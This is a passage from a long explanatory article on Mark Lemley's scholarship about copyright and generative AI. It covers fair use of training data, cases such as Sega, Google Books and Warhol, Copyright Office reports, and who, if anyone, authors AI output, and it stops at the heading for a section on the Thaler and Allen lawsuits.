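# Mark Lemley's scholarship on generative AI and copyright

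## Copyright, machine reading and Mark Lemley before 2020

Mark Lemley is an American law professor whose articles on copyright and machine learning are among the most discussed in the dispute over whether companies may train artificial intelligence on other people's books, pictures and music without permission. He is the William H. Neukom Professor at Stanford Law School and directs its Program in Law, Science and Technology. He wrote *Fair Learning* (2021) with Bryan Casey, with whom he had already published an account of how machine learning works. They argue that copying a work to learn its unprotected parts is presumptively fair. *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024) covers what the systems produce. Both papers build on rules that American courts developed before 2020, mostly in cases about video games, search engines and library books.

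Lemley has also represented the defendants in copyright suits against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), which he wrote with the Yale computer scientist Cooper, discloses this work and states that he was working for no clients as of July 2026. His work for Meta ended on 13 January 2025, when he announced on LinkedIn that he had dropped the company over chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's "descent into toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness", as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta Lawyer Lemley Quits AI Case Citing Zuckerberg ‘Descent’* (2025). Meta had just announced an end to its US fact-checking and diversity programmes and a change to its rules on hateful conduct, according to the ABA Journal's *Stanford Law prof fires Meta as client*. In the same post, quoted in SFGate's *Prominent Bay Area lawyer skewers Mark Zuckerberg, fires Meta as a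 client* (2025), Lemley wrote that Meta was on the right side of the copyright dispute and that he hoped it would win. *Fair Learning* predates all three suits, so he had already published the position he later defended in court.

### What copyright covers and how an owner proves infringement

US copyright attaches automatically to any original work of authorship as soon as somebody records it in a form that is more than fleeting. The originality requirement is easy to meet. In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey say that almost anything longer than a sentence meets it, as does an accidental stroke of the pen, and that people create several copyrighted works a day just by writing emails and doodling. Even a compilation of bare facts can qualify if somebody chose or arranged them with a little creativity. Protection lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, so almost any large collection of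 recent text, sound or images consists mainly of copyrighted material.

Under the idea-expression dichotomy, copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the ideas, facts or functions in it. A biographer owns the sentences of a biography, but anyone may take the dates and events from it. A programmer's copyright covers the code but not the task it performs. Anyone may also reuse stock plot devices. American courts consider this limit so basic that copyright law would be unconstitutional without it.

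A copyright owner who sues must show that the defendant actually copied the work, because independently creating the same words or notes is not infringement. Direct evidence is often missing, so courts also accept proof that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar enough to suggest copying, or a similarity so striking that only copying could explain it. The results can be odd when the defendant is human. Benjamin Sobel's *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis* (2017) cites a court's finding that George Harrison had "subconsciously" copied a song by the Chiffons. A jury found that Michael Bolton had access to an obscure Isley Brothers song because radio stations played it where he lived as an adolescent, nearly three decades before he released his own song.

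A plaintiff who proves copying must also show substantial similarity, meaning that the defendant took enough of the protected expression for the two works to strike their audience as alike. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic version of the test, works are substantially similar if an ordinary observer, not hunting for differences, would "regard their aesthetic appeal as the same". The comparison excludes unoriginal elements, even if they are what sells the work. *Copyright for Literate Robots* (Grimmelmann 2015) points out that the test depends on how readers perceive the works. It cites a 2014 article on the audience's role in infringement, which Lemley wrote with Jeanne Fromer long before chatbots raised new problems for this part of the law.

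### Fair use

A defendant who did take protected expression can still win by proving fair use. Judges developed this defence over centuries, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act in 1976 with four factors for courts to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount and substantiality of what the defendant used, relative to the whole work;
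4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

The statute does not explain which purposes favour the defendant or how much copying is too much, and the Supreme Court has refused to set bright-line rules for fair use. In 1985 the Court called market effect the most important factor. In 1994, in a case about a rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", it put new emphasis on purpose, asking whether the later use was "transformative".

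The word "transformative" came from Pierre Leval, a federal judge, who had argued in a 1990 article that fair use must employ the material "in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original". It misleads people who take it literally. A film version of a novel transforms the book a great deal, but the statute reserves the right to make adaptations to the copyright owner. An exact copy, however, can be transformative if it serves a new purpose. One court excused a newspaper that printed revealing photographs of a beauty queen to explain the scandal they had caused. Another excused a publisher that reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters, in reduced size, as historical artefacts in a book about the band. Machines normally copy whole works without altering them, so whether their copying is transformative depends on its purpose.

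### Copies that nobody reads

A training set is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning system works out its rules. A program learns to tell cats from dogs, for instance, by trial and error on photographs. Training sometimes involves millions or billions of examples. Somebody has to copy each item onto a computer to assemble the set, and developers usually keep the copies to test later versions of the program. Training then produces more copies, some perhaps too short-lived to count as copies in law. Sobel describes a partial workaround, a Google technique called federated learning, in which the data stay on users' devices and only small updates to the model are sent to the company. Most developers in 2017 used central datasets, and many had not asked permission.

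These copies can infringe even if they never reach the public, because the Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work and makes no exception for copies made in private.

In the leading case, the video game publisher Accolade wanted to sell titles for Sega's Genesis console but rejected a licence that would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of all its games. Its engineers bought a console and three Sega cartridges, converted the machine code into readable form, and studied the printouts until they knew what a game needed to run. They put their findings in a manual, which Accolade then used to write its own games. By its employees' account, the only Sega code in the finished games was a file of about 20 to 25 bytes, in programs of at least 500,000 bytes.

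In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that intermediate copying may infringe whatever the final product contains. He rejected Accolade's arguments that such copying infringes only if the end product does, and that its copying was lawful simply because it gave access to unprotected ideas. Accolade won only on fair use. Reinhardt held that taking the code apart was fair because it was the only way to reach the elements that copyright does not protect, and because Accolade had a legitimate reason to want them.

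A company that trains a model is in much the same position. It cannot deny that its internal copies are copies, so it needs fair use, and *Sega* supports that defense. But Reinhardt's holding was cautious. It depended on the copying being necessary, and it concerned software, whose protected text a person cannot read without converting it first.

Grimmelmann drew a broader principle from the case. Accolade's staff had studied the games without playing them for entertainment, and its customers never received Sega's expression, so in his view the copying was a non-expressive use, one that took facts and functions from the work but not its expression. This differs from the theory that a lawful end excuses the copying that leads to it. Dish Network, a television company, sold recorders that skipped advertisements, and a court thought the feature fair but refused to excuse the copies of programmes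 that Dish made in-house to test it. If a lawful end were enough, Dish should have won on both points. Grimmelmann found the result easier to explain on the theory of non-expressive use, since Dish's employees had watched the copies.

### Google Books, and a signal the other way

After *Sega*, courts also allowed this kind of copying for pictures and prose. Search engines could copy photographs to make thumbnails, and a plagiarism checker could copy students' papers to compare them with others. In 2014 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, approved a search tool run by HathiTrust, a library consortium. The tool listed which scanned books contained a given word but displayed none of their text.

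The largest of these cases came a year later. Google had scanned more than 20 million books from research libraries, many of them in copyright, and let the public search them. Unlike HathiTrust, it also showed extracts. A search showed at most three "snippets" from a book, each normally an eighth of a page, and repeating the search did not produce more. Google permanently withheld one snippet on every page and one full page in ten. It also turned off the display for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a single snippet might be all a reader wanted.

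Leval wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), which held that all of this was fair use. The court found the purpose of the scans highly transformative because they let people learn about the books, such as whether they contained a term or how usage had changed over the centuries. Google's profit motive did not defeat the defence, and neither did the possibility of some lost sales, because an author has no exclusive right to supply information about a book. The court was more cautious about snippets, which it approved "at least under present conditions", relying heavily on the limits on their display.

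Leval reasoned that the fourth factor, market harm, concerns the market for a work's protected expression, so an author suffers no legal injury when a reader finds a single fact in a snippet and does not buy the book. Sobel noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the court's approval of the cookbook exclusion. Cookbooks and dictionaries are largely factual, so if only expression counts, Google could have shown far more of them, whatever the effect on their sales.

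In 2018 the same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that automatically recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels. For $500 a month, clients could search the recordings and watch, download and share clips of up to ten minutes. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.*, the judges found the viewing function only somewhat transformative. They also found that it gave clients virtually all the Fox programming they wanted to see and deprived Fox of licensing fees that such clients had shown they would pay.

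Lemley and Casey list *TVEyes* among the reasons to fear that courts might turn against machine learning, though they allow that its facts might distinguish it. The facts do distinguish it, because Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, and the court condemned giving viewers the programmes, not the copying that made the broadcasts searchable. The court's reasoning about lost licences is more worrying for AI developers, because a company that pays nothing for training data can also look like a customer who has declined to pay.

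### Robots as readers and as writers

Grimmelmann wrote that the cases had established, "almost by accident", that "reading by robots doesn't count" in copyright law, a line later writers repeatedly quoted. By robots he meant computer programs as well as mechanical devices. On his account, a company may copy an entire work word for word if the copy is used only as input to a process that makes no expressive use of it. He warned that treating copying for human readers as infringement while allowing bulk copying for machines was drawing the law towards a system in which humans play a surprisingly peripheral part.

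Sobel, then an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, asked what would happen once machines began to write. He identified two premises behind tolerating machine copying. One is that a machine cannot consume expression as a reader does, and the other is that its copying does not affect the market for expression, the only market that copyright secures. Both hold for a program that identifies faces, because the photographer did not create the geometry of a face. A program that trains on songs to compose songs may satisfy neither, because it extracts value from the way composers express themselves and its cheap output could displace them.

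He thought a ruling that training infringed copyright might stop valuable research or drive it abroad, while a ruling that it was fair use might let powerful firms divert income from the people whose work made their products possible. In comments to the US Patent and Trademark Office, *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, Sobel (2019) called the troublesome applications "market-encroaching" and said software might drive human composers out of stock and background music. He wanted policymakers to find ways of getting authors paid, which fair use cannot do because it is an all-or-nothing defence.

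The 2017 article also raised two puzzles about the systems themselves. A student had trained a model on every frame of the film *Blade Runner*, and it produced a silent, blurry but sometimes recognisable version of the whole film. Sobel thought it plausible to treat such a model as itself an infringing work. He also imagined a system trained on every funk recording except those of James Brown. Since all funk owes something to Brown, the system might produce a song substantially similar to one of his, even though its records would prove it had never had access to his work. Sobel left the second puzzle open, partly because AI output in 2017 was still a novelty and did not replace anyone.

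In the opening pages of *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey quote Grimmelmann's remark and immediately add that it is "no longer quite so true".

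## 2020 to 2021: "Fair Learning" and the case for training on copyrighted works

Lemley and Casey thought courts might soon stop tolerating machine copying, partly because machines could now do more with the works they copied. Search engines only indexed them, but by 2020 some newer systems could compose music and write passable journalism. Lemley and Casey posted a draft of *Fair Learning* in February 2020, and the Texas Law Review published the final version in 2021. Most of their reasons for allowing training were practical, but one concerned the purpose of copyright.

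### Why training should be lawful

The practical case starts with the quality of the systems, because a developer who can use only licensed works ends up with a smaller dataset that has systematic gaps. Lemley and Casey imagine a car that misses a stop sign at night in the rain, and an airport scanner that misidentifies women of colour. Face recognition makes more mistakes with small racial groups because it has fewer of their faces to learn from, and the remedy is to collect more. Engineers at IBM and MegaFace did so, using millions of photographs that their owners had released for free reuse. The press attacked them for it, and some articles suggested using copyright to restrain them. Lemley and Casey thought copyright was the wrong way to do that. They also admitted that more data would reassure critics who fear face recognition's errors but not those who fear it because it works.

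"Fair Learning" also argues that licensing training data is impractical. A training set can contain works by millions of owners, and most photographs carry no information about who owns them. A developer who buys a licence from the company that compiled the set is still liable, however careful the developer was, for every picture the company had no right to license. A ruling for copyright owners would therefore not get them paid, but would stop the training or leave it to companies such as Google and Facebook that had already gathered data for other purposes.

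The possible damages made this worse. The owner of a registered work can claim statutory damages without proving loss, up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement. For one million works, the maximum is $150 billion. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 a work, or $750 million to $30 billion for the same million works. These figures are better evidence of the pressure on a defendant than of what a court would award. The Georgetown legal scholar Atkinson, who opposes fair use for AI companies, puts the theoretical maximum in one suit against OpenAI at $1.5 trillion in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?*, but expects a few billion dollars at the high end.

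Lemley and Casey's last argument, which they called perhaps their strongest, is that developers generally copy works to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. A photographer's copyright covers choices such as composition and lighting, but a carmaker uses the photograph because it shows a stop sign. People can learn from a book without legal risk because copyright does not restrict reading, but a computer has to make a copy to do the same.

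Older rules give factual works narrow protection and give none to expression that cannot be separated from its idea. Because these rules depend on what the plaintiff created, they do not solve the problem for training sets full of ordinary novels and songs. Lemley and Casey proposed to look instead at the defendant's reason for copying, which in law means the developer's purpose. They wrote throughout about what AI systems "want", but conceded in a footnote that the systems do not really want anything.

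### The test and its limits

*Fair Learning* argues that copying should be presumptively fair under the first fair use factor if its purpose is to access, learn and use the unprotected parts of a work. The second and third factors, the nature of the work and the amount taken, should not defeat that presumption, since a system can learn from fiction as well as fact and has to take in the whole work to do so. The fourth factor, market effect, should outweigh it only if the use directly interferes with the work's core market. Losing the chance to charge AI developers a fee should not be enough. In a 2007 article, Lemley had criticised the contrary view as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already requires the user to pay one.

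A company that trains a self-driving car on photographs of stop signs passes the test easily. The presumption applies because the company copies the photographs to teach the car what stop signs look like. It copies each photograph whole, and some may be creative, but neither fact matters much. Photographers don't take pictures to sell as training data for cars, so the copying doesn't threaten their core market.

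The presumption does not apply to a system built to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande or Taylor Swift, because its developer copies the songs for their expression. The output may also compete with the originals. Lemley and Casey did not condemn such training outright, since a developer might use the same songs to build a detector of infringing copies or a program that writes parodies. They concluded that fair use was unlikely to protect a Swift imitator whose songs were similar enough to infringe, a standard that courts had been loosening in music cases. Another scholar had argued that the market harm would be small because fans want the real star. Lemley and Casey replied that lesser-known artists could lose sales among customers who care only about the sound.

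The presumption does not normally cover copying a competitor's whole training database either. The compiler owns the database's creative selection and arrangement, and its value lies in training, so a rival's copying directly affects its core market. Mahari and Longpre, in *Discit ergo est* (2024), reached a similar conclusion about the small, specially written datasets that teach a chatbot to follow instructions. Unlike a scraped web page, such a dataset has no use other than training, so a court cannot treat training as a new use.

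A footnote adds a limit that proved important. Fair learning protects copying, but it may not give anyone a right to access works that are not publicly available, so developers will often have to pay for a copy.

### Human readers and the Texaco case

Lemley and Casey wanted the privilege to cover people as well as machines. People now also have to copy in order to read, because opening an e-book, unlike opening a paper book, makes copies in a computer's memory. They would also protect people who copy industry standards that have become law, and news organisations that show footage of historic events.

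Lemley and Casey's main example is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). The Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files or to take into the laboratory. The scientists wanted the graphs and data in the *Journal of Catalysis*, not its prose, and they could lawfully have copied the results by hand. Lemley and Casey thought this was a plausible case of fair learning.

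The Texaco example shows how far "Fair Learning" had moved from *Sega*, where copying was fair because the engineers had no other way to reach the unprotected parts of the code. A Texaco chemist could have copied the data out by hand. The example also fits awkwardly with the paper's own reading of the fourth factor, market effect, since researchers who want the data are the core market of a scientific journal.

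### Does the principle cover generative AI?

The article appeared before ChatGPT, and it places language models on both sides of its distinction. The introduction treats a system that generates natural language as an easy case, because it needs examples of how people string words together in ordinary conversation. Later, Lemley and Casey list programs that write journalism and poetry among those that can replicate the work of creative professionals, and a present-day chatbot fits both descriptions.

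Lemley later read the article narrowly. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), which he wrote with Peter Henderson and four others, cites it for models that do not directly generate content and calls generative uses more complex. Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*, also found that it left some questions about generative AI open. But some defenders of generative AI drew on the article in a public consultation, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*.

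Two passages support the wider reading. The first, which the authors credit to Grimmelmann, separates learning from output. People learn music by singing other people's songs, so perhaps an AI should be free to learn what makes a Grande song sound like one, and the law should judge only what it then produces. The second suggests that even learning from protected expression could be fair if the developer uses that knowledge for a different practical purpose. But the authors hedge both with "perhaps" or "arguably", and neither is part of the presumption. Anyone who cites *Fair Learning* as authority that companies may train general-purpose generative models is therefore relying on these suggestions rather than on the paper's test.

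### What the Supreme Court changed

When the article went to press, the Supreme Court had heard *Google v. Oracle* but not decided it, and Lemley and Casey worried that the idea of transformative use might not survive. In 2021 the Court kept the idea and held that Google could reuse code from the Java programming interface in its Android phone software. It considered the use transformative because programmers could apply their existing skills on a new platform. The decision helps AI developers, since Google had copied code word for word for a commercial product, but it helps them less with novels and songs because the code was largely functional.

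*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) was stricter. Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to the magazine publisher Condé Nast without paying Goldsmith. The Court held that a new meaning or message was not enough for the first factor to favour the foundation. It found that this particular licence had much the same purpose as the photograph usually did, which was to illustrate a magazine piece about Prince. It also treated the difference in purpose as a matter of degree, which courts must weigh against considerations such as commercial gain.

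Lemley and Casey also cared more about purpose than about changes to the work, so *Warhol* supports their approach in that respect. But a presumption of fair use is harder to defend when courts have to weigh how much the purposes differ. The ruling also leaves room to argue about which use counts. If training is a separate use, its purpose is to build a model, which differs from the purpose of a novel. But if courts consider what the model will do, a song generator has the same purpose as the songs it was trained on.

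Treating training as a separate use also supports a defence that does not depend on separating ideas from expression. University researchers, not companies, discovered that AI models improve with larger and more varied datasets. On this view, they copied works to create a new technology, much as Google did, and that purpose is transformative even if the model learns from expression. Courts would treat any output that closely resembles a training work as a different use. This defence covers generative AI more securely than the fair learning presumption does, but it is too broad, because a company can describe a great deal of copying as research for a new product. A good purpose also settles only one of the four fair use factors.

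### Do language models use expression?

The U.S. Copyright Office argued in a report, which does not bind courts, that courts must consider how a model will eventually be used. It released a "pre-publication" version on 9 May 2025, the same month the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and the head of the Office. The Office had not released a final version by July, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

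The Office thought that building a general-purpose model from a large and varied dataset would often be transformative, but it rejected the argument that such training is non-expressive. Developers train language models on passages hundreds of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The models therefore learn how authors choose and arrange words across whole documents, which the Office called "the essence of linguistic expression". It added that developers of image generators could use plain pictures from street-view cars and security cameras, yet often choose stock photography because it looks good. This point is strong on Lemley and Casey's own terms, because security footage would work well for training a stop-sign detector. Charlesworth (2025) went further and argued that all four fair use factors weigh against generative AI.

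A defender of *Fair Learning* can answer that a model may process expression without keeping any author's protected share of it. Nobody owns grammar, or the usual shape of a detective story. Brauneis shows why this answer does not end the dispute, by separating three meanings of "expression":

- The expression that makes up a work. Generative models use it in training, and so do people who learn from the work.
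- Expression that would infringe if it reappeared in a new work. Models rarely reuse it, but neither do human authors.
- Expression as something a reader feels. Only here do machines differ from people, because they have no aesthetic reactions.

Brauneis thinks a machine's lack of feeling is a poor reason to excuse copying, since copyright protects the value of works for education as well as entertainment. He argues that a defence based on the lack of infringing output would have to excuse copying by human learners too. He regards that as a radical expansion of fair use, though Lemley and Casey wanted at least part of it.

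In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed Lemley and Casey's term "fair learning" and asked whether a developer's choices had substantially increased memorization, a model's retention of specific training text. They examined Pythia, an open-source language model. Its training data combined 22 datasets and repeated the ones its creators rated highly, so the model saw some of them, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. One measure was whether Pythia, given 40 tokens of a text, produced the next ten exactly. Because the documents left out of training were chosen at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of repetition.

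This shifts the question from why a developer copied to how carefully it built the model, which gives a court something to measure. But the measures don't distinguish memorized facts from memorized expression, so a judge would still have to separate the two.

### Is training like human learning?

The Copyright Office also called the comparison with human learning faulty. A student cannot copy every book in a library and justify it as education, but has to buy or borrow the books. Brauneis observes that authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from. *Fair Learning* already concedes much of this in its footnote on access. The remaining dispute is whether a developer who has bought one copy may make more for training.

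The Office thought AI training differed from human learning in both the copying and its results. People keep imperfect impressions of what they read, while developers make perfect copies and build a model that produces new work at superhuman speed. Lemley and Casey answer that people and machines should each be free to learn in the way they naturally do. That is a fair reply about the copies, but it does not address the speed, which matters because it may reduce authors' sales, an issue that courts took up in 2025.

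Atkinson (2026) argues in *Unfair Learning* that every argument for letting AI companies copy works without permission applies at least as well to people, who transform what they read more thoroughly and memorize less of it. Society could therefore exempt both from needing permission, only people, or neither. Atkinson favors exempting neither, because if everyone were exempt, nobody would have to pay for a film or a book again.

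The argument is strong against a company that wants an exemption only for itself, but weaker against Lemley and Casey, who accept equal treatment and whose presumption would not help someone who copies a film to watch it. Textbooks are a harder case for them because a student who copies one wants only the facts. The presumption therefore applies, and the publisher has to rely on the fourth fair use factor and on students being its core market.

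### Can developers buy licences?

The claim that licensing is impossible is now the most dated of the reasons "Fair Learning" gave in 2021. OpenAI agreed to license part of the Associated Press archive in July 2023, and deals with News Corp, Condé Nast, Reddit and others followed. The Copyright Office cited press reports that the picture agency Shutterstock had earned $104 million in a year from AI licensing and that the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million.

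In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) argues that these deals prove little. He points out that many of them cover access, or the right to summarise current news, as well as permission to train. Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue over them. A single publisher can also supply only a small share of the text used in training. The *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Sag does not expect a collecting society to fill the gap either. Music societies know which songs get played, but no one can reliably trace which works shaped a model's answer. The society would have to divide its money among everyone who had ever posted online, and each share would be too small to be worth sending.

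Supporters of licensing reply that its feasibility should not be judged against the whole internet, because professional books and journalism come from a manageable number of publishers whom the large developers can afford to pay. The Office took a similar view, saying that the fourth factor disfavours unlicensed use where licences are available to meet developers' needs, but that there is no market to harm where the barriers to licensing prove insurmountable. Sag's figures are a good argument against requiring a licence for every blog post and holiday photograph, but they do not show why a developer should get a newspaper's archive for free when the newspaper is willing to sell it.

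Lemley's objection about circularity still applies to that archive. The Office acknowledged the problem and relied on the *Texaco* court's limit, which counts only "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" licensing markets. But a company that buys a licence merely to avoid a lawsuit helps to create such a market, which weakens the fair use defence of companies that have not paid. In June 2026, Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* warned that the emerging prices and deal structures would be hard to change once they became normal.

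## 2023 to 2024: Who is the author of AI output, and how copying is proved

Lemley (2024) argued in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* that AI output would change copyright law more than the dispute over training would. He was referring to ordinary output, which does not closely resemble any particular existing work. He expected output that closely resembles an existing book or picture to be rare. Under copyright law, it is hard to determine who wrote ordinary AI output, and harder to determine when somebody has copied it.

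### Who supplies the expression?

Copyright does not protect the idea of painting a comet over a beach at sunset, but it does protect a painter's expression of that idea, including the brushstrokes and the choices of colour and composition. Lemley thought this division worked well when carrying out an idea was the hard part and therefore needed a reward. Image generators such as Dall-E and Midjourney now do that part in seconds. The user names a subject and perhaps asks for a different background or style, and the system decides nearly everything a painter would have decided. Chatbots do the same for stories, including the characters and plot devices. People then contribute mainly unprotected ideas, and the expression comes from a machine that US law does not recognise as an author.

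Lemley thought the prompt, the instructions a user gives the system, was the most plausible remaining source of human authorship. A request for a new pop song leaves almost everything open, while one for a song that Drake and The Weeknd might have written together is more specific. Someone who asks for a song in their own style, with a certain mood and particular lyrics, has put real creative effort into the request, and US law requires very little originality. Basing copyright on the prompt would reward that effort and disregard whatever the machine added.

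The resulting protection would be thin. It could not cover the ideas or functional instructions in the prompt, or the system's expression of them. It could cover only the few details specific enough to count as more than ideas, and only if someone can trace them into the finished work. Some systems leave even less to protect because they rewrite the user's prompt before acting on it.

Most generators also start from a random seed, a value that changes each time so that the same prompt gives different results. This reduces the user's control, and courts have denied copyright to people who set up the conditions for a work but could not control how it developed. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court denied copyright to the designer of a wildflower garden because nature had determined how the garden grew. Artists such as Jeff Koons and Dale Chihuly also have others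 make much of their work, but their assistants are human, so somebody is the author of the result.

### Two pictures of penguins

The essay's main example of the problem with proving copying involves two people, here called Ana and Ben, who each ask Midjourney for an impressionist painting of penguins having a picnic at a beach. Their pictures will differ, because the system generates each one afresh from the model, the prompt and a random seed, but they may look alike. Ana sees Ben's picture and sues him.

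Ana must show that Ben copied from her and that he took protected expression. If both were painters, the likeness would be her best evidence of copying. Courts now tend to assume that a defendant had access to anything published online, so similarity often decides the dispute. But these two pictures look alike because Ana and Ben had the same idea and because the model has its own way of depicting penguins and picnics, and Ana can't claim credit for either the idea or the model's style.

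Proof of copying therefore has to rely more on evidence of access. Ben may well have seen Ana's picture, but under prompt-based copyright the question is whether he saw her prompt, and people do not usually publish their prompts. Lemley wanted courts to demand a plausible account of how the defendant got the prompt. A cautious defendant could also keep records showing that he worked without it.

Even if the two prompts match word for word, Ben may have written his independently, which is not infringement. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who had never read Keats but somehow composed "Ode on a Grecian Urn" anew would be the author of his version. Such a coincidence is quite likely with a one-line prompt, though fanciful with a whole poem. Courts have sometimes attributed apparent coincidences to subconscious copying, as in the George Harrison case, but Lemley argued that they cannot attribute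 a similarity produced by an AI to the machine's subconscious.

Even if Ana proves that Ben copied her prompt, she loses, because a request this simple is only an idea. By the same reasoning, Ben could download her picture and sell it. A longer, more creative prompt would give her some protection. Anyone who duplicated the resulting picture would infringe, because the copy would include whatever her prompt had contributed. If the other picture were only similar, she would have to show that the shared features came from the creative details of her prompt. Ben might also copy a creative prompt exactly and get a picture that looked nothing like hers. When Matthew Sag tried variants of the penguin prompt on several systems, adding the word "impressionist" was enough to produce some very different images.

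Ben could also start from Ana's picture and try different prompts until he got something close to it. Lemley thought this was arguably lawful, by analogy with the reverse engineering in *Sega*, though no court had ruled on it. But if Ben happened to recover her actual prompts, he would probably infringe by using them. A deliberate imitator would then be safe as long as he used different words, which is odd for a law meant to reward creative prompting.

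Lemley overstates the difficulty of proving copying when he writes that even virtual identity between two works may not prove it. He cites a report that ChatGPT gives different people almost the same answer to the same question. That may be true of short texts. But if every picture starts from a new random seed, two users are unlikely to get identical pictures by chance, so an exact match is good evidence that one copied the other's file. This randomness would therefore help Ana prove that Ben had copied her picture, even though it weakens her claim to be an author.

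### Thin rights, no rights or new rights

Courts and lawmakers therefore have to choose between protecting prompts, which would create narrow rights that are hard to enforce, and protecting nothing, which would leave copyright covering a shrinking share of what people make. Lemley wrote that a limited prompt-based approach made sense in general, but towards the end of the essay he became more favorable to having no protection. He reasoned that the public would get, instantly and for free, things that used to take time and money, and that copyright is necessary only if too little would be created without it. He thought copyright might not matter for most ordinary creativity in ten years.

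He doubted that businesses would accept this. People tend to feel that anything valuable should have an owner, an instinct the legal scholar Rochelle Dreyfuss called "if value then right". Lemley predicted that powerful companies would press for a new right in AI output and would probably get it, though he hoped they would not. Because users can reach similar results independently, such a right would have to be limited to identical output or rely on a way of tracking files, such as watermarks. He also warned that narrow rights tend to expand. When the Supreme Court upheld copyright in photographs in 1884, it relied on the photographer's creative choices, such as pose and lighting, and Lemley reads the original protection as limited to those choices. Courts now often protect photographs strongly even when they involve few such choices.

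In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) describes social media users who respond to good AI videos by announcing that they will copy them because nobody owns AI output. On Lemley's analysis they are taking a risk, since a video may include a script, editing or other material that a person created.

In the essay, Lemley also responds to scholars who thought existing ideas of authorship could accommodate AI. Dan Burk argued in 2020 that nobody treats a paintbrush or a saxophone as an author, and that software is no different. Lemley replied that this understates what AI already does, and that Burk still has to decide which human was closest to the creative work. Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman wanted the law to recognise the AI itself as the author, which they thought more honest than relying on legal fictions. US law does not allow that, although Lemley conceded that this is hard to reconcile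 with its treatment of corporations as authors. He added that AI companies did not seem to be asking for the rights, and that some assigned any rights they had to their users.

Edward Lee's view was closer to Lemley's. Lee would give creators copyright in AI-prompted works that show at least a minimally creative selection or arrangement of elements. Lemley assumed that picking one of the four images Midjourney offers would not qualify. He also thought it unclear who the creator would be, since several people could claim that role, such as the programmer, the person who trained the model, the owner of the computer and the user. He saw the same difficulty in British law, which treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work as its author. He cited *Li v. Liu*, a 2023 decision of the Beijing Internet Court, as evidence that China takes the same approach. Lee's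 proposal would still protect far more than Lemley's, because a user who chose and arranged elements could claim the finished work, while Lemley would protect only the traces of the prompt in it.

### The Copyright Office and the 624 prompts

The US Copyright Office had begun to face these questions before the essay appeared. In February 2023 it limited the registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a work with AI-generated images, to the parts a human had clearly created, including the text but not the images. That December it refused to register *Suryast*, an image an artist made by asking an AI to render his own photograph in the style of Van Gogh.

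The best-known refusal concerns Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen applied to register the picture without mentioning AI, but the U.S. Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used it and asked how he had made the picture. The Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit Allen later brought, recounts his answers. He had entered prompts at least 624 times, chosen an image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He would not reveal the prompts because, he said, that would be like explaining a magic trick. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused the application in December 2022 and twice more in 2023.

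The Office's reasoning matches the first step of Lemley's argument. Allen said his prompts described the subject, tone, style and composition, and the Office classed all of these as ideas. It compared him to a collector who commissions a painting and rejects several attempts before accepting one. It also cited other people's results, including four different rabbits that Midjourney produced from a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears. Several had high ears and one was missing an ear. The Office reasoned that hundreds of attempts showed how little control a user had, and that effort alone is not enough for copyright. But it was more cautious than Lemley about random seeds, saying that randomness does not itself prevent registration and only shows how much of the expression came from the machine.

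In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office set out a general position on the authorship of AI output in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*. The report followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on this subject. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors, at least with the technology then generally available. People keep the copyright in their own work if it is perceptible in the output, and they do not lose protection by using AI as an aid. By January 2026, the Office had registered thousands of works made with AI.

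The Copyright Office protects what people add before or after the AI generates the output, such as a drawing they upload or an edit they make, and for now gives no protection on the basis of a prompt alone. This supports Lemley's claim that AI output leaves the usual core of copyright without an author, but counts against his suggestion that practice was moving towards prompt-based copyright.

### Thaler and Allen in court

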